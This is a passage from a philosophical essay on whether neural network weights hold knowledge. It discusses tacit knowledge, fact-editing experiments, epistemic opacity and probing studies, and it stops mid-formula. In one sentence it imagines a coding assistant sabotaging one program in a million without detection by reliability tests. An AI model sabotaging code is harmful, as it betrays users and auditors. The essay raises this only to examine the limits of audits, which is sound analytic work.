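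Ramsey and colleagues also trained Network B, in the same way but with one extra proposition. Its weights differed from Network A's throughout, whereas a database would only have gained an entry, and they could not identify any of the differences as the new proposition. They point out that training on other lists of propositions would produce any number of other networks that also correctly classify "dogs have fur" as true. In their view, these networks' weights and units have nothing in common that would make "stores the information that dogs have fur" a useful scientific category.

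Ramsey and colleagues took no position on whether human memory works this way. That question doesn't arise for a language model, because it is a neural network. If the argument is right and large networks resemble Network A, a model can hold the information that Paris is the capital of France even though no part of it is that belief.

### Mixed together but separable

Even if every weight serves many facts, it does not follow that the facts are not separate. Suppose a unit multiplies two inputs by the weights 5 and 1 and adds the results. The total is a code for a city, with 4 for Berlin and 6 for Paris. The input for the Eiffel Tower is (1, 1), so the total is 5 + 1 = 6, or Paris. The input for the Brandenburg Gate is (1, −1), so the total is 5 − 1 = 4, or Berlin. Both totals depend on both weights, so neither weight belongs to a single landmark.

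Adding 1 to both weights makes them 6 and 2. The total for the Eiffel Tower becomes 8, so the network now places it in Rome. The total for the Brandenburg Gate is 6 − 2 = 4, so it stays in Berlin. Every weight has changed, as between Networks A and B, but the network's answer has changed only for the Eiffel Tower.

The differences between A and B are weak evidence for another reason. The two networks were trained separately, and there are usually many ways to perform the same task, as the two nine-number networks for "exclusive or" showed. B could therefore differ from A everywhere even if each stored its propositions tidily.

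Still, facts in a real network may not be separable. If the example also included St Stephen's Cathedral, with the input (1, 0) and the output 5 (Vienna), the edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome would also move the cathedral to Paris. No change to the two weights could move the tower without moving at least one of the other two landmarks. A network that stores many facts in few weights could have this problem on a large scale, and inspecting the weights one by one cannot show whether it does.

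### Davies's account of tacit knowledge

In 1990 the philosopher Martin Davies proposed a way to distinguish a network that tacitly knows a rule from one that merely behaves as if it did. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) explains Davies's account and applies it to language models.

Davies placed tacit knowledge between explicit knowledge of a rule and mere conformity to it. A system has explicit knowledge of a rule if the rule is written down inside it and the system consults it, as some older AI programs did. A system merely conforms to a rule if its outputs fit the rule, whatever is going on inside. One system can therefore conform to many different rules. In Budding's example, a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs may conform equally well to "pointy ears mean cat" and "slitted pupils mean cat". The philosopher W. V. Quine had raised this problem against the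 linguist Noam Chomsky, who held that speakers tacitly know the grammar of their language. Quine asked what makes one set of rules the real one if many sets fit what people say and nobody has any of them in mind.

Davies answered with three constraints. One, which he called *semantic description*, requires that the system's inputs and outputs stand for something. A language model meets this constraint because its inputs and outputs consist of words.

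*Causal systematicity* requires that when several inputs and their outputs follow a common pattern, a common cause inside the system produces those outputs. For example, the same mechanism should produce the answer "Paris" for every question about where the Eiffel Tower is. A system that has memorised the answer to each question separately does not meet this requirement.

The two networks for "exclusive or" illustrate the difference. Both answer 1 when only the first input is on and when only the second is on. In the network that subtracts "both" from "at least one", the unit h1 produces the answer in both cases, so forcing h1 off makes both answers wrong. The alternative network has a separate unit for each case, so forcing one of them off makes only one answer wrong. An experimenter can therefore answer Quine by forcing units off, which shows that the subtracting network has a common cause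 for the pattern "exactly one input is on" and the alternative network does not, even though their outputs are the same when no unit is forced off.

Davies's remaining constraint is *syntactic structure*, in a sense unrelated to grammar. It requires inputs that belong together to share some property that triggers the common cause. For example, a network might have a pattern of activations that is present whenever the input mentions the Eiffel Tower. Without a shared property, nothing would send all those inputs through the same mechanism.

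Davies thought that most networks fail this constraint. A network that spreads each representation over many units has a slightly different pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" than in "a cup of coffee", because the surrounding words affect it. No single pattern is present in every phrase about coffee. He concluded that such networks cannot be causally systematic and so have no tacit knowledge.

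Davies's account doesn't require that anyone can put the common cause into words. Budding distinguishes knowledge that is tacit because it is hard to find from knowledge that is tacit because nobody could describe it, even in principle. Popper would not count the second kind as objective knowledge, since he required that a book be decipherable to qualify. It could still be knowledge on Davies's account, because it guides what the system does.

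### Budding's case for language models

Budding replies that Davies asked for too much. A language model turns each word into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and words with similar meanings get similar embeddings. She argues that inputs with similar meanings don't need to share an identical property, as long as their embeddings are close enough for the network to process them in the same way.

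The subtracting network supports her on one point, that inputs can share a property that affects the network without looking alike. The input with only the first unit on and the input with only the second unit on have no active unit in common, but both turn on h1 because the two values in each add up to more than 0.5.

Closeness can be at most part of the explanation. The Eiffel Tower and the Brandenburg Gate are both famous landmarks in European capitals, so their embeddings are probably fairly similar, but the network has to give different answers for them. Some small differences in the numbers must therefore change its answer, while others must not. Whether the network does this in the way Davies requires depends on the later processing, which only experiments can reveal.

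### Editing a stored fact

Budding relies mainly on an experiment from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), in which Kevin Meng and colleagues tried to find where a language model stores a fact and then change it.

Meng and colleagues used a method called causal tracing to locate facts. They gave the model a phrase such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and corrupted its activations until it no longer answered "Paris". Then they restored the original activations a few at a time to see which ones brought "Paris" back. The most important ones were in the middle layers, in parts of the network called MLP (multilayer perceptron) modules. They proposed that such a module works rather like a dictionary, in which the activations for "Eiffel Tower" serve as the key and the value returned includes the tower's location.

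They tested this by changing the module's weights so that the same key returned a different value, such as one for Rome. They called the method rank-one model editing, because it makes what mathematicians call a rank-one change to a table of weights. If W is the table, x is the key, and a and b are lists of numbers, then:

```
new weights:       W + a bᵀ
change in output:  a (b · x)
```

The product b · x measures how strongly the key x matches the chosen pattern b. The edit to the two-weight unit above has the same form, with a = 1 and b = (1, 1). The product is 2 for the Eiffel Tower, 0 for the Brandenburg Gate and 1 for the cathedral, which is how far each total moved. A rank-one change can alter every number in the table without affecting keys that don't match the pattern.

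Meng and colleagues tested whether an edit carried over to other ways of asking about the same fact and whether it left unrelated facts unchanged. Budding reports that the edits did well on both tests, though not perfectly. In one of her examples, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin mentions passing the Brandenburg Gate on a walk to the tower. She takes these results as preliminary evidence that the module acts as a common cause of the kind Davies required, and that some language models therefore have tacit knowledge of facts.

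In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues replicated the earlier results and found that edits in other places worked about as well. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the fact was stored where the edit took place.

This can happen even in the nine-number network. Replacing −1.5 with −2.5 made it answer 1 whenever at least one input is on. Replacing the −1 in the output row with 0 instead would give the same four answers, because the output unit would ignore h2. Only the first change alters h2 itself, the part that detects "both".

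Budding grants that causal tracing may not reliably find the right place, and suggests that a fact may be spread over several layers. That would be compatible with Davies's account, which requires a common cause but not a single location. The edit inserts a new association, which the model then uses to answer many different questions. This is good evidence that those questions share something, probably a similar representation of the Eiffel Tower, and so it supports Budding's view about syntactic structure. It is weaker evidence that the original answer, "Paris", came from one common cause, a difficulty she does not raise. The model might have stored the tower's location several times, with the inserted association overriding all the copies. To rule this out, an experimenter would need to disable the original mechanism and check that all the answers about the tower's location fail together.

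The imperfect scores also allow a different interpretation. *Connectionism, competence, and explanation* (1990) describes a standard account, by the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, in which a tidy theory of a network describes only an idealised part of its behaviour. On this account, tacit knowledge of the theory does not explain the network's behaviour. "The model knows that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris" would be a good approximation, but explaining the exceptions would require a description of the weights and activations. Calling an approximate common cause "knowledge" may be partly a matter of choice. An auditor would care more about how often the approximation fails, and on which questions.

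Both editing experiments are now old. Budding notes that Meng and colleagues worked with GPT-J, an early language model. She expects newer models to have tacit knowledge too, but does not show that they do. In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues edited their small language model by hand and avoided one problem with the earlier work by not assuming at the start that a particular module held what they wanted to change.

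### Knowledge in a system and knowledge available to it

Even if Budding is right, this kind of tacit knowledge may be less than people mean by "knowing" a fact. She notes that many philosophers would not call it knowledge, because a person can follow a rule of grammar without the concepts needed to state it. A belief can also help with almost any task, whereas a rule of grammar helps mainly with forming and understanding sentences. Budding sets these objections aside and aims only to show that tacit knowledge could explain what a model does.

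In 1993, the philosopher Andy Clark and the psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith distinguished knowledge in a system from knowledge available to the system. A young child may speak grammatically for years before she can pick out a verb or explain why a sentence is wrong. The grammar is in her, since it guides her speech, but she cannot yet use it for anything else. Clark and Karmiloff-Smith argued that children later redescribe to themselves what they can already do, which makes that knowledge available for new purposes. They thought the simple networks of the time lacked any such process.

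Network A fits their description. It contains the information that dogs have fur, but can use it only to answer "true" or "false". Language models are harder to classify. If a model uses the edited location of the Eiffel Tower when describing a walk, the information is available for more than completing one sentence. A more demanding test would ask which language the ticket sellers speak, or how long the train from Munich takes. The model may get some of these questions right and others wrong, so a fact can be more or less available to it. A model may even store a fact that never appears in its output.

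Someone can use a fact for many tasks without being able to report how they use it. Ryle gives the example of a witty person who can joke on any subject but can't give a recipe for making jokes. Similarly, a model could use what is in its weights very flexibly without being able to describe how, which limits what an auditor can learn by asking it.

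## The view that weights are an instrument and knowledge begins with people

A thermometer helps a nurse find out that a child has a fever, but the thermometer doesn't know it. People who see networks as instruments say the same about weights. On this view, training produces a device whose outputs depend usefully on its inputs, and knowledge begins when a person learns something from an output. A network's skills and stored information aren't enough to show that its weights are knowledge, because a thermometer is also reliable, and the height of its mercury carries information about temperature.

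Random-looking weights are weak evidence that a network contains nothing worth calling knowledge, though they seem to fit the view that knowledge begins with people. *Two ways to knowledge?* (Tucny, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) examined transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, that had learned to solve two physics problems. The weights looked random and had no recognisable link to the structure of the physics. But a compressed novel also looks random, and people can recover the whole text from it. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) describes a proposal to interpret the behaviour of the whole model instead of expecting each weight to stand for something, as mass and velocity do in a formula.

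The comparison with a thermometer is also imperfect because people know why a thermometer works, while nobody can give a similar explanation of a large network.

### Epistemic opacity

The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person doesn't then know everything about the process that bears on whether to believe its result. It is *essentially* opaque if the person could never know all of this, given human limits.

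In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) take the person to be missing the steps of a justification. A computer may produce and discard steps too fast for anyone to read them, or a person may have a record of every step but no time to check it. The nine-number network is not opaque to a reader who has worked through its table, but Mistral's model is essentially opaque to everyone, because nobody lives long enough to check the multiplications behind a single word.

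Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?* (2025), argues that people can't understand the world through neural networks because they don't know what procedure a trained network's steps carry out, rather than because there are too many steps. A weather simulation also takes more steps than anyone could follow, but its programmers know that it applies the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move.

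### Suggesting an idea and justifying it

Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, argues that a network's opacity is a problem when scientists treat its output as a finding, but not when they use it only to decide where to look. The argument draws on a distinction in philosophy of science between the context of discovery, in which someone arrives at an idea, and the context of justification, in which people examine the reasons for accepting it. A chemist may get an idea from a dream, and it doesn't matter that dreams are unreliable if experiments then support the idea.

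One of his two cases comes from the mathematics of knots. Mathematicians suspected a connection between the geometric and algebraic properties of knots but did not know precisely what it was. In 2021, Alex Davies, Petar Veličković and colleagues trained a network to predict a knot's signature, an algebraic property, from its geometric properties. The network was right about 78 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing, so there was probably a connection.

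The researchers then measured how much a small change in each geometric property affected the network's error. Three properties mattered most. The mathematicians combined these into a new quantity, the "natural slope", and conjectured how it was related to the signature. They constructed unusual knots that broke their first conjecture, revised it, and proved the result:

```
|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c · vol(K) · inj(K)⁻³
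```

Here σ(K) is the signature of the knot K, c is a fixed number, and vol and inj are two other geometric measurements. The theorem limits how far twice the signature can be from the slope. The proof doesn't mention the network, so a mathematician could check every line without knowing about it.

Duede rejects the objection that working out which inputs mattered was already a form of interpretation, arguing that the inputs were never opaque and that the researchers could have found the important ones by trying different combinations. This seems right, because their method showed which properties the network's predictions depended on, but not how the network used them.

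In Duede's other case, from 2018, seismologists trained a network to predict where aftershocks would follow a large earthquake. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, the best existing theory scored 0.583 and the network scored 0.85, so there was room for a better theory. The seismologists compared the network's forecasts with known physical quantities and found three, all related to stress in the rock, that together accounted for nearly all the variation in its forecasts. None of the three was among the network's inputs or outputs. Duede says it doesn't matter whether the network represents them internally, because only the revised theory needs justifying. Geophysicists can judge that theory by how well it fits basic physics and predicts aftershocks.

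The earthquake case is less clear-cut than the knot case. A proof is valid regardless of where the idea came from, but the seismologists picked their three quantities because they matched the network's predictions. If the network had learned a quirk of its data, the quantities might reproduce it, and testing the theory on the same earthquakes would not reveal the mistake. The justification is fully independent of the network only if the theory also succeeds on earthquakes that were not used to train the network.

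Neither case shows that the weights contained no knowledge. A colleague's hunch can also lead to a theorem without appearing in the proof, and the colleague may know a great deal. The aftershock network beat the existing theory, so its weights must have captured something about aftershocks that the theory had missed. A thermometer, by contrast, only applies a regularity that its makers already know. A defender of the instrument view can reply that the pattern in the weights became knowledge only when seismologists connected it to stress in the rock. But someone who says this accepts that the weights contained something and objects only to calling it "knowledge".

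Duede's argument also doesn't cover every use of networks. He accepts that opacity matters when the output is itself the result, as when a network predicts a protein's structure. Many answers from language models are used this way, since a person who asks a chatbot about a drug dose usually wants to act on the answer rather than use it as a starting point for research.

### A long proof and an opaque checker

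A computation can be impossible to follow from beginning to end without being opaque in the way a network is. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, discuss Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's 1977 proof of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Appel and Haken argued that it was enough to check 1,834 particular graphs (diagrams of points joined by lines). A supercomputer took more than a month to check them, and nobody has found a proof that people can check without a computer.

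In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem made mathematics partly an experimental science. He thought that anyone who accepts the theorem relies on the premise that carefully written programs give true results, and that no one can establish that premise by pure reasoning.

Duede and Davey side with Tyler Burge, who compared the computer to memory. A mathematician in the middle of a long proof may remember having proved an earlier step. She doesn't test her memory first or vouch for it in the published proof. She relies on the reasoning she remembers, although she would withdraw the proof if she found she had misremembered. Appel and Haken's program likewise carried out reasoning that they understood and could have done themselves with enough time. At any moment they could in principle have said which graph it was checking and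 how. They had to test the machine, but they believed the theorem because of the reasoning it carried out.

Suppose a mathematician trains a network on graphs that can be coloured with four colours and graphs that can't. It classifies new graphs without mistakes, then classifies all the 1,834 graphs as colourable. Duede and Davey say she has strong evidence for the four colour theorem, but only the kind a thermometer with a good record would give her. They argue that the network can't count as doing her reasoning because nobody knows what procedure it follows.

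This difference matters even to people who don't care whether mathematics is experimental. If Appel and Haken's result were wrong, the cause would be a mistake in their argument, a bug or a hardware fault, and people know how to look for all of these. The network, by contrast, might follow a rule that works on every graph in its tests but fails on one of the 1,834. Without knowing the rule, nobody can tell on which graphs it might fail.

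An opaque network can still lead to mathematical knowledge if its output is checked by a transparent method. If it classified one of the graphs as impossible to colour, a mathematician could try to confirm this by hand. In another of Duede and Davey's examples, a language model helped researchers construct a 512-member "cap set", a collection of points that satisfies a certain rule. The previous record was 496, and people could verify the new set directly.

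If a language model writes a proof in a formal language, an ordinary program can check each step, and people understand how that program works. Duede and Davey conclude that mathematicians then know the theorem through the checker, even if the proof is too long for anyone to read and the network remains opaque. Few other subjects have such a checker. Weather forecasts, for example, can't be derived from axioms.

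### What it takes to understand why

Scientists usually want to know why something happens as well as whether it will. Beisbart asks when a network that predicts an event enables a scientist to understand why it occurs. He considers a scientist who can train the network and interpret its output, but knows little about what happens in between. Researchers have forecast the weather this way using almost no meteorology, and their results were only slightly worse than those of a leading conventional model.

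Philosophers disagree about what an explanation is, so Beisbart draws his conditions from what several theories have in common:

- There is an explanation, which means an argument that leads to the event and includes something like a law of nature, a cause or a mechanism, without irrelevant information.
- The explanation is correct, or at least fits the important facts.
- The scientist accepts it.
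- The scientist can reason with it, for example by working out what would have happened if conditions had been different.
- The scientist has good reason to accept it.

Beisbart tests whether a network explains what it predicts by writing out the prediction as an argument. The first premise is the input, such as today's temperatures and pressures. The second is that the weather develops as the network calculates. The forecast follows, but the second premise contains no law or cause. It might break down into premises that do, but a scientist who has only trained and run the network cannot tell. In a conventional simulation, programmers put the laws in themselves.

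Researchers do sometimes find a law inside a network. Pablo Lemos and colleagues (2023) trained one on the movements of the planets and extracted Newton's law of gravitation from it. But they had designed parts of the network to represent forces between pairs of bodies, and had built in two of Newton's other laws. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out". The researchers had not built in the law of gravitation itself, but they knew where to look for it because they already had most of the theory.

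The other conditions are hard to meet without having an explanation. A scientist may reasonably believe that the network contains a correct one, much as someone may trust that Berta knows where the party is without knowing themselves. But the scientist can't reason with an explanation she doesn't have. She can vary the network's inputs and see what changes, but Beisbart doubts that this counts as understanding why, since at best the understanding would belong to the scientist and the computer together.

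Such experiments can still reveal causes. In one study, a different kind of machine-learning model reproduced the observed global warming when its inputs included the human contribution, but not when they omitted it. This is evidence that people caused at least part of the warming, provided that changing this input doesn't also change some other cause. Researchers usually need to know a lot about the subject already to rule that out.

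Beisbart considers whether very broad success would show that a network had found the real explanation. He thinks this argument doesn't apply to present networks, because they typically have a narrow range of uses and may succeed by picking up correlations. That describes a weather network well, but it fits a large language model much less well, since the model can discuss weather, law and chemistry. Broad success would make it more likely that the model contains explanations, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi's "no miracles" argument suggests, but it would not reveal what they are.

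Beisbart says that scientists usually don't know whether a network contains an explanation; he doesn't claim that networks contain none. His argument therefore supports the instrument view's claim that running a network doesn't by itself give people understanding, but it leaves open what the weights contain.

### Justified belief without transparency

Durán and Formanek argue that a scientist can be justified in believing the results of a reliable computer simulation even if nobody can follow its steps. If people could believe only what they can follow step by step, they would have to give up most simulations. Durán and Formanek call their theory computational reliabilism. It builds on the philosopher Alvin Goldman's idea that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to a good espresso machine. If a good cup comes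 from a reliable machine, rather than by luck from a bad one, the next cup is likely to be good too.

Goldman's original theory doesn't require the believer to show that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek do ask scientists for reasons to trust the methods they use to establish reliability. They admit that they can't say where this chain of reasons ends. They list four sources of evidence:

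- Verification and validation. Verification checks that the program correctly solves the equations it is supposed to solve, and validation compares its results with observations.
- Robustness analysis, which checks whether models built in different ways agree.
- The record of which methods have worked and which have failed.
- Expert judgement, which they consider rather weak by itself.

Some of this evidence is harder to get for networks. People verify a simulation by comparing it with equations written beforehand, but a trained language model has no such equations for most of what it does. Agreement between networks is also weaker evidence if they learned from the same text, because they may have learned the same mistakes.

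Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning and argues that accuracy alone is not enough. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on about 1,850 identity photographs to distinguish criminals from other people by their faces. Durán puts its accuracy at about 95 per cent. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, accuracy fell to 48 per cent, which suggests that the original labels did match some pattern in the photographs. Durán still denies that the network's output would justify calling anyone a criminal. Crime depends on laws and social circumstances, and the network used only facial features.

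To exclude such cases, Durán asks for three kinds of evidence. Technical tests should show that the program performs well, the program should properly use the concepts and theories of its field, and other researchers should have had the chance to debate and replicate its results. Even then, a program may be reliable only in some places. IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, did well in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to those of local doctors.

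These requirements make computational reliabilism more plausible, but also less independent of interpretation than it first appears. Experts can reject the face network without examining its weights because they know that faces are the wrong evidence. They can't so easily reject a network that might be misusing suitable evidence. For example, a network that diagnoses cancer from medical scans might base its answers on a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves on its images. Tests on scans from other hospitals could expose this, but only if somebody thinks to run them.

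If a network does pass every test, Durán and Formanek's theory gives its user a justified belief, and if the belief is true, many reliabilists would say that the user knows it. This is a serious reply to anyone who thinks that people can't gain knowledge from a process they don't understand. But it doesn't show that the weights are knowledge, because in Durán and Formanek's definition the believer is a person and the computer is the process that leads to the belief. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) says more cautiously that reliability gives people defeasible reasons to use outputs in action and further deliberation. These reasons to rely on a network would be just as good if it looked up its answers in a table.

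Reliability in Durán's sense is also too weak a standard for some audits. A coding assistant that sabotages one program in a million could count as reliable, but an auditor would need to find that one program. Whether behavioural tests alone can find it is also disputed.

### Whether scientists keep control

Humphreys fears that computers are displacing people from the centre of science. If people can't translate a network's own representations of the world into human concepts, they can't judge its work by human standards. In *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, Ratti (2026) makes this worry more precise and argues that Humphreys overstates it.

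Ratti adapts his definition of epistemic control from debates about autonomous weapons. It has two conditions, and each can be met to a greater or lesser degree. *Tracking* requires that a tool work according to the standards of the field, and that scientists can establish that it does. *Tracing* requires that at least some scientists can follow how the tool reached its result, in terms their field accepts. Biologists have both kinds of control over the standard laboratory method for copying DNA, because they can check each stage against agreed benchmarks and explain how it contributes to the result.

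Ratti argues that how much control scientists lose depends on what they want to do. Cancer researchers who want to explain how a tumour develops need to know how its genes and proteins interact, and they can't read this from a large network. Researchers who only want to sort tumours into types can judge an opaque network by comparing its classifications with clinical and laboratory measurements. This requires independent measurements, which may not exist for a new kind of prediction.

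Ratti also points out that people make many decisions about a network before and after training, such as which data to use and whether it is worse to miss a tumour or to report one that isn't there. These decisions matter, but they give people less control than he suggests. A teacher who sets an exam decides what counts as a good answer, yet a student can still pass by memorising answers without understanding them. Similarly, a team could make all of these decisions carefully and still produce a network that diagnoses cancer from a scanner's mark.

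Ratti accepts that scientists have only partial control over networks, and adds that networks also influence scientists' goals. Molecular biologists have traditionally wanted to explain mechanisms, but networks are better suited to prediction and classification, so biologists who adopt them have a reason to pursue those goals instead. He thinks this shift can happen without scientists noticing and is already well under way in biology.

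## What experiments find stored in weights

People who disagree about whether weights are knowledge should expect different experimental results. If a network is like one of Popper's unread books, it may contain facts that never appear in its answers, and people may be able to learn things from it that nobody knew. If it is only an instrument, it may contain nothing beyond a useful connection between inputs and outputs. Researchers have tested some of these expectations, mostly on small models they could train themselves or look inside.

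### Right answers that a model never gives

A language model that answers a question wrongly may still hold the right answer. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured how often this happens. They start with a list of plausible answers, some right and some wrong, and a method that gives each answer a score. They then pair every right answer with every wrong one and calculate:

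```
K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs
```

Suppose the question is which city is the capital of Australia. The list has three wordings of the right answer and four wrong cities, which makes 12 pairs. With made-up scores, it might look like this:

| Answer | Score from outputs | Score from activations |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra (right) | 0.25 | 0.9 |
| Canberra, Australia (right) | 0.04 | 0.8 |
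| The city of Canberra (right) | 0.007 | 0.4 |
| Sydney | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| Melbourne | 0.08 | 0.2 |
| Perth | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| Brisbane | 0.003 | 0.1 |

The outputs rank "Canberra" above three of the wrong answers, "Canberra, Australia" above two and "the city of Canberra" above one, so K is 6/12, or 0.5. The activations put only one pair in the wrong order, "the city of Canberra" and "Sydney", so K is 11/12, or about 0.92. This model would usually answer "Sydney", although its activations separate right answers from wrong ones much better than its outputs do. Gekhman and colleagues call this difference hidden knowledge.

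For the real measurement, the researchers tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They collected 1,000 answers to each question from each model and had another language model grade them. They scored the answers from the outside in three ways, including asking the model whether an answer was true. To score them from the inside, they trained a probe, a small model that predicts from the activations whether an answer is right.

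The probe's K was higher than the best outside method's for every model and every type of question, by 40% on average. The gap was 57% for Google's Gemma and 14% for Meta's Llama. These percentages are relative, so a rise from 0.5 to 0.7 would count as 40%.

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76. The probe put all eight answer pairs in the right order, compared with three for the outputs. The probe's top answer, "Volvo Buses", never appeared among Gemma's 1,000 answers. For 9% of all the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it.

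The probe learned from other questions, so it can't have memorised the answers to these. It could still be detecting something more general than the model's knowledge of a particular fact. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) tested whether a model's own activations predict its mistakes better than another model's activations do. On factual questions where the models disagreed, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5%. Much of what a probe detects may be the difficulty of the question, which any similar model's activations would also reveal. Difficulty can't explain the results in *Inside-Out*, though, because K compares answers to the same question.

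*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) raises a different worry. It examined false answers that models produce by association, such as "BMW" from "B58". The same internal components produced these answers and the correct ones. The activations mainly indicated that the model was recalling something, and gave little indication of whether it was true. The probe still got the Volvo question right, but it is far from being a lie detector. When Gekhman and colleagues had it choose among each model's 1,000 answers, accuracy rose only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Adding the right answer to the list whenever the model had failed to produce it raised accuracy to 32.0%.

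### Memorised but out of reach

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, found one way a model can hold a fact and be unable to produce it. To do this, they controlled everything their models read. They invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography of each, giving a date and city of birth, a university, a subject, an employer and a place of work. They trained a small language model on these biographies until it could almost perfectly predict the start of each fact when it reached that point in the text. Then they trained it further on questions and answers about half of the people, and asked it the same kinds of question about the other half.

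The model answered 9.7% of the questions correctly. It did better on birth dates, which always came straight after the name, getting 33% right. A larger model and more training did not help. But accuracy rose to 96.6% when each person had five biographies with different wording and sentence order.

In the model trained on one biography per person, a probe could predict the employer only about 2% of the time until the words immediately before the employer's name, where accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. In the model trained on five, the probe was almost always correct right after the person's name. The first model seems to have learned something like "a person with this birthday, this university and this subject works for Meta", so a question that gives only Anya Briar Forger's name lacks the details it needs to produce the employer.

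The employer must be in the first model's weights, since the model can complete the biography and has no other source for it. This is an especially clear example of what Clark and Karmiloff-Smith call knowledge that is in a system but not available to it.

Real training data repeats well-known facts in many forms, so large models should have less trouble with well-known facts than with rare ones. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested this with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models. They count a fact as *encoded* if the model can supply it when given the original article up to where the fact appears. They count it as *known* only if the model can answer four questions about it, two in each direction. For example, a model may be able to name the club where Oasis played their first gig, but not the famous band that played its first gig at the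 Boardwalk.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, among the strongest models in the study, had encoded 95 to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25 to 33% of them without "thinking" (writing out intermediate steps before answering). Thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that models had encoded but could not recall without it. The gap between popular and obscure facts was a few percentage points for encoding and often more than 25 for recall.

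"Encoded" is a lenient standard because a hundred-word passage may help a model guess, though Calderon and colleagues tried to leave out facts a reader could guess. They also suggest that the right prompt might bring out hidden knowledge that seems to be accessible only through activations. This is plausible because *Inside-Out* used a single wording of each question, and a thousand failures with that wording don't show that the model would fail with every wording.

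An auditor should therefore treat a model's failure to answer a question as poor evidence that its weights don't contain the answer. A company may test its model on dangerous questions, get no correct answers, and release it, even though the model would answer them if the right paragraph came before the question.

### Information depends on the reader

Someone who supplies the preceding sentences can get a person's employer from the model with one biography per person, but someone who supplies only a name cannot. Claude Shannon's standard measure of information ignores such differences between readers. By that measure, a pile of encrypted messages contains a great deal of information about the sender's plans, because anyone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, even though in practice people without the key learn nothing from them.

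Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, put the reader into the definition. Let X be the message, Y what the reader wants to predict, and V the set of prediction methods that the reader is able to use. Then:

```
H(Y | X)            = lowest average of −log₂ p(y | x), over all methods in V
usable information  = H(Y | no message) − H(Y | X)
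```

Here p(y | x) is the probability that a method gives to the outcome that occurs. The penalty, −log₂ p bits, is 0 for a reader who was certain and right, and 1 for a reader who gave the outcome a probability of one half. Usable information is the amount by which the message lowers the reader's average penalty. If V contains every possible method, usable information equals Shannon's measure.

In the nine-number network for "exclusive or", let X be the two inputs, each on half the time and independent of the other, and let Y be the correct output. A reader who can't see the inputs can do no better than give each output a probability of one half, for a penalty of 1 bit. If the reader sees the inputs but can only base predictions on a weighted sum of them, no choice of weights lowers the average penalty, so the inputs contain 0 bits of usable information for this reader. If the same reader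 sees h1 and h2 instead, the weighted sum h1 − h2 equals the correct output, so the usable information is 1 bit.

The network calculates h1 and h2 from the inputs alone, so it cannot add information in Shannon's sense. But it puts the information into a form that a simple decoder can use. Xu and colleagues make the same point about decryption, and argue that much of what neural networks do is make information usable in this way.

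The definition suggests that weights are uninterpreted only relative to a set of readers. The weights and architecture determine every output, so a reader with unlimited computing power could work out everything the network would do. Human readers can work out almost none of this by looking at the numbers. They can learn more from the same weights if researchers invent a better method, which enlarges V, or if someone translates the weights into a form that people can already use.

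The definition also improves on Popper's condition that a book must be decipherable in principle. Popper in effect allows every possible method, so almost nothing fails his test. An auditor has certain methods, a budget and a deadline, and needs to know what can be learned from the weights within those limits. The definition prevents the reader from inventing a new key for each message, as in the KDW example, because one method has to work for all messages and is penalized whenever it is wrong.

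Using the definition this way has two difficulties. First, it gives an average over many messages, while an auditor usually has one set of weights to examine. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version for single cases, which can be negative if the reader would have predicted better by ignoring the message. A misleading interpretation of a network would have a negative value. Second, the definition measures only prediction, and someone with the four-row table can predict the small network perfectly without knowing how it works.

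### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Johannes Kepler could predict where planets would be because he had found that their orbits are ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with his law of gravitation. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a neural network that has learned to predict orbits resembles Kepler or Newton.

Researchers simulated planets moving according to Newton's laws, turned the planets' positions into 10 million sequences, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict each next position. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

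To find out what the network had learned, Vafa and colleagues gave it new tasks. They reasoned that a learner with little data has to extrapolate, and that how it does so reveals its assumptions. In Newton's theory, everything about an orbit follows from the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which together make up its *state*. They made 100 small datasets, each with a different quantity calculated from the state, and trained the network a little further on each. If it had learned to use the state, it should have made similar predictions for orbits in similar states. But it often made different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state, and similar predictions for orbits in very different states.

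They also trained it to predict the force on each planet. According to Newton, this depends on the two masses and the distance r between them:

```
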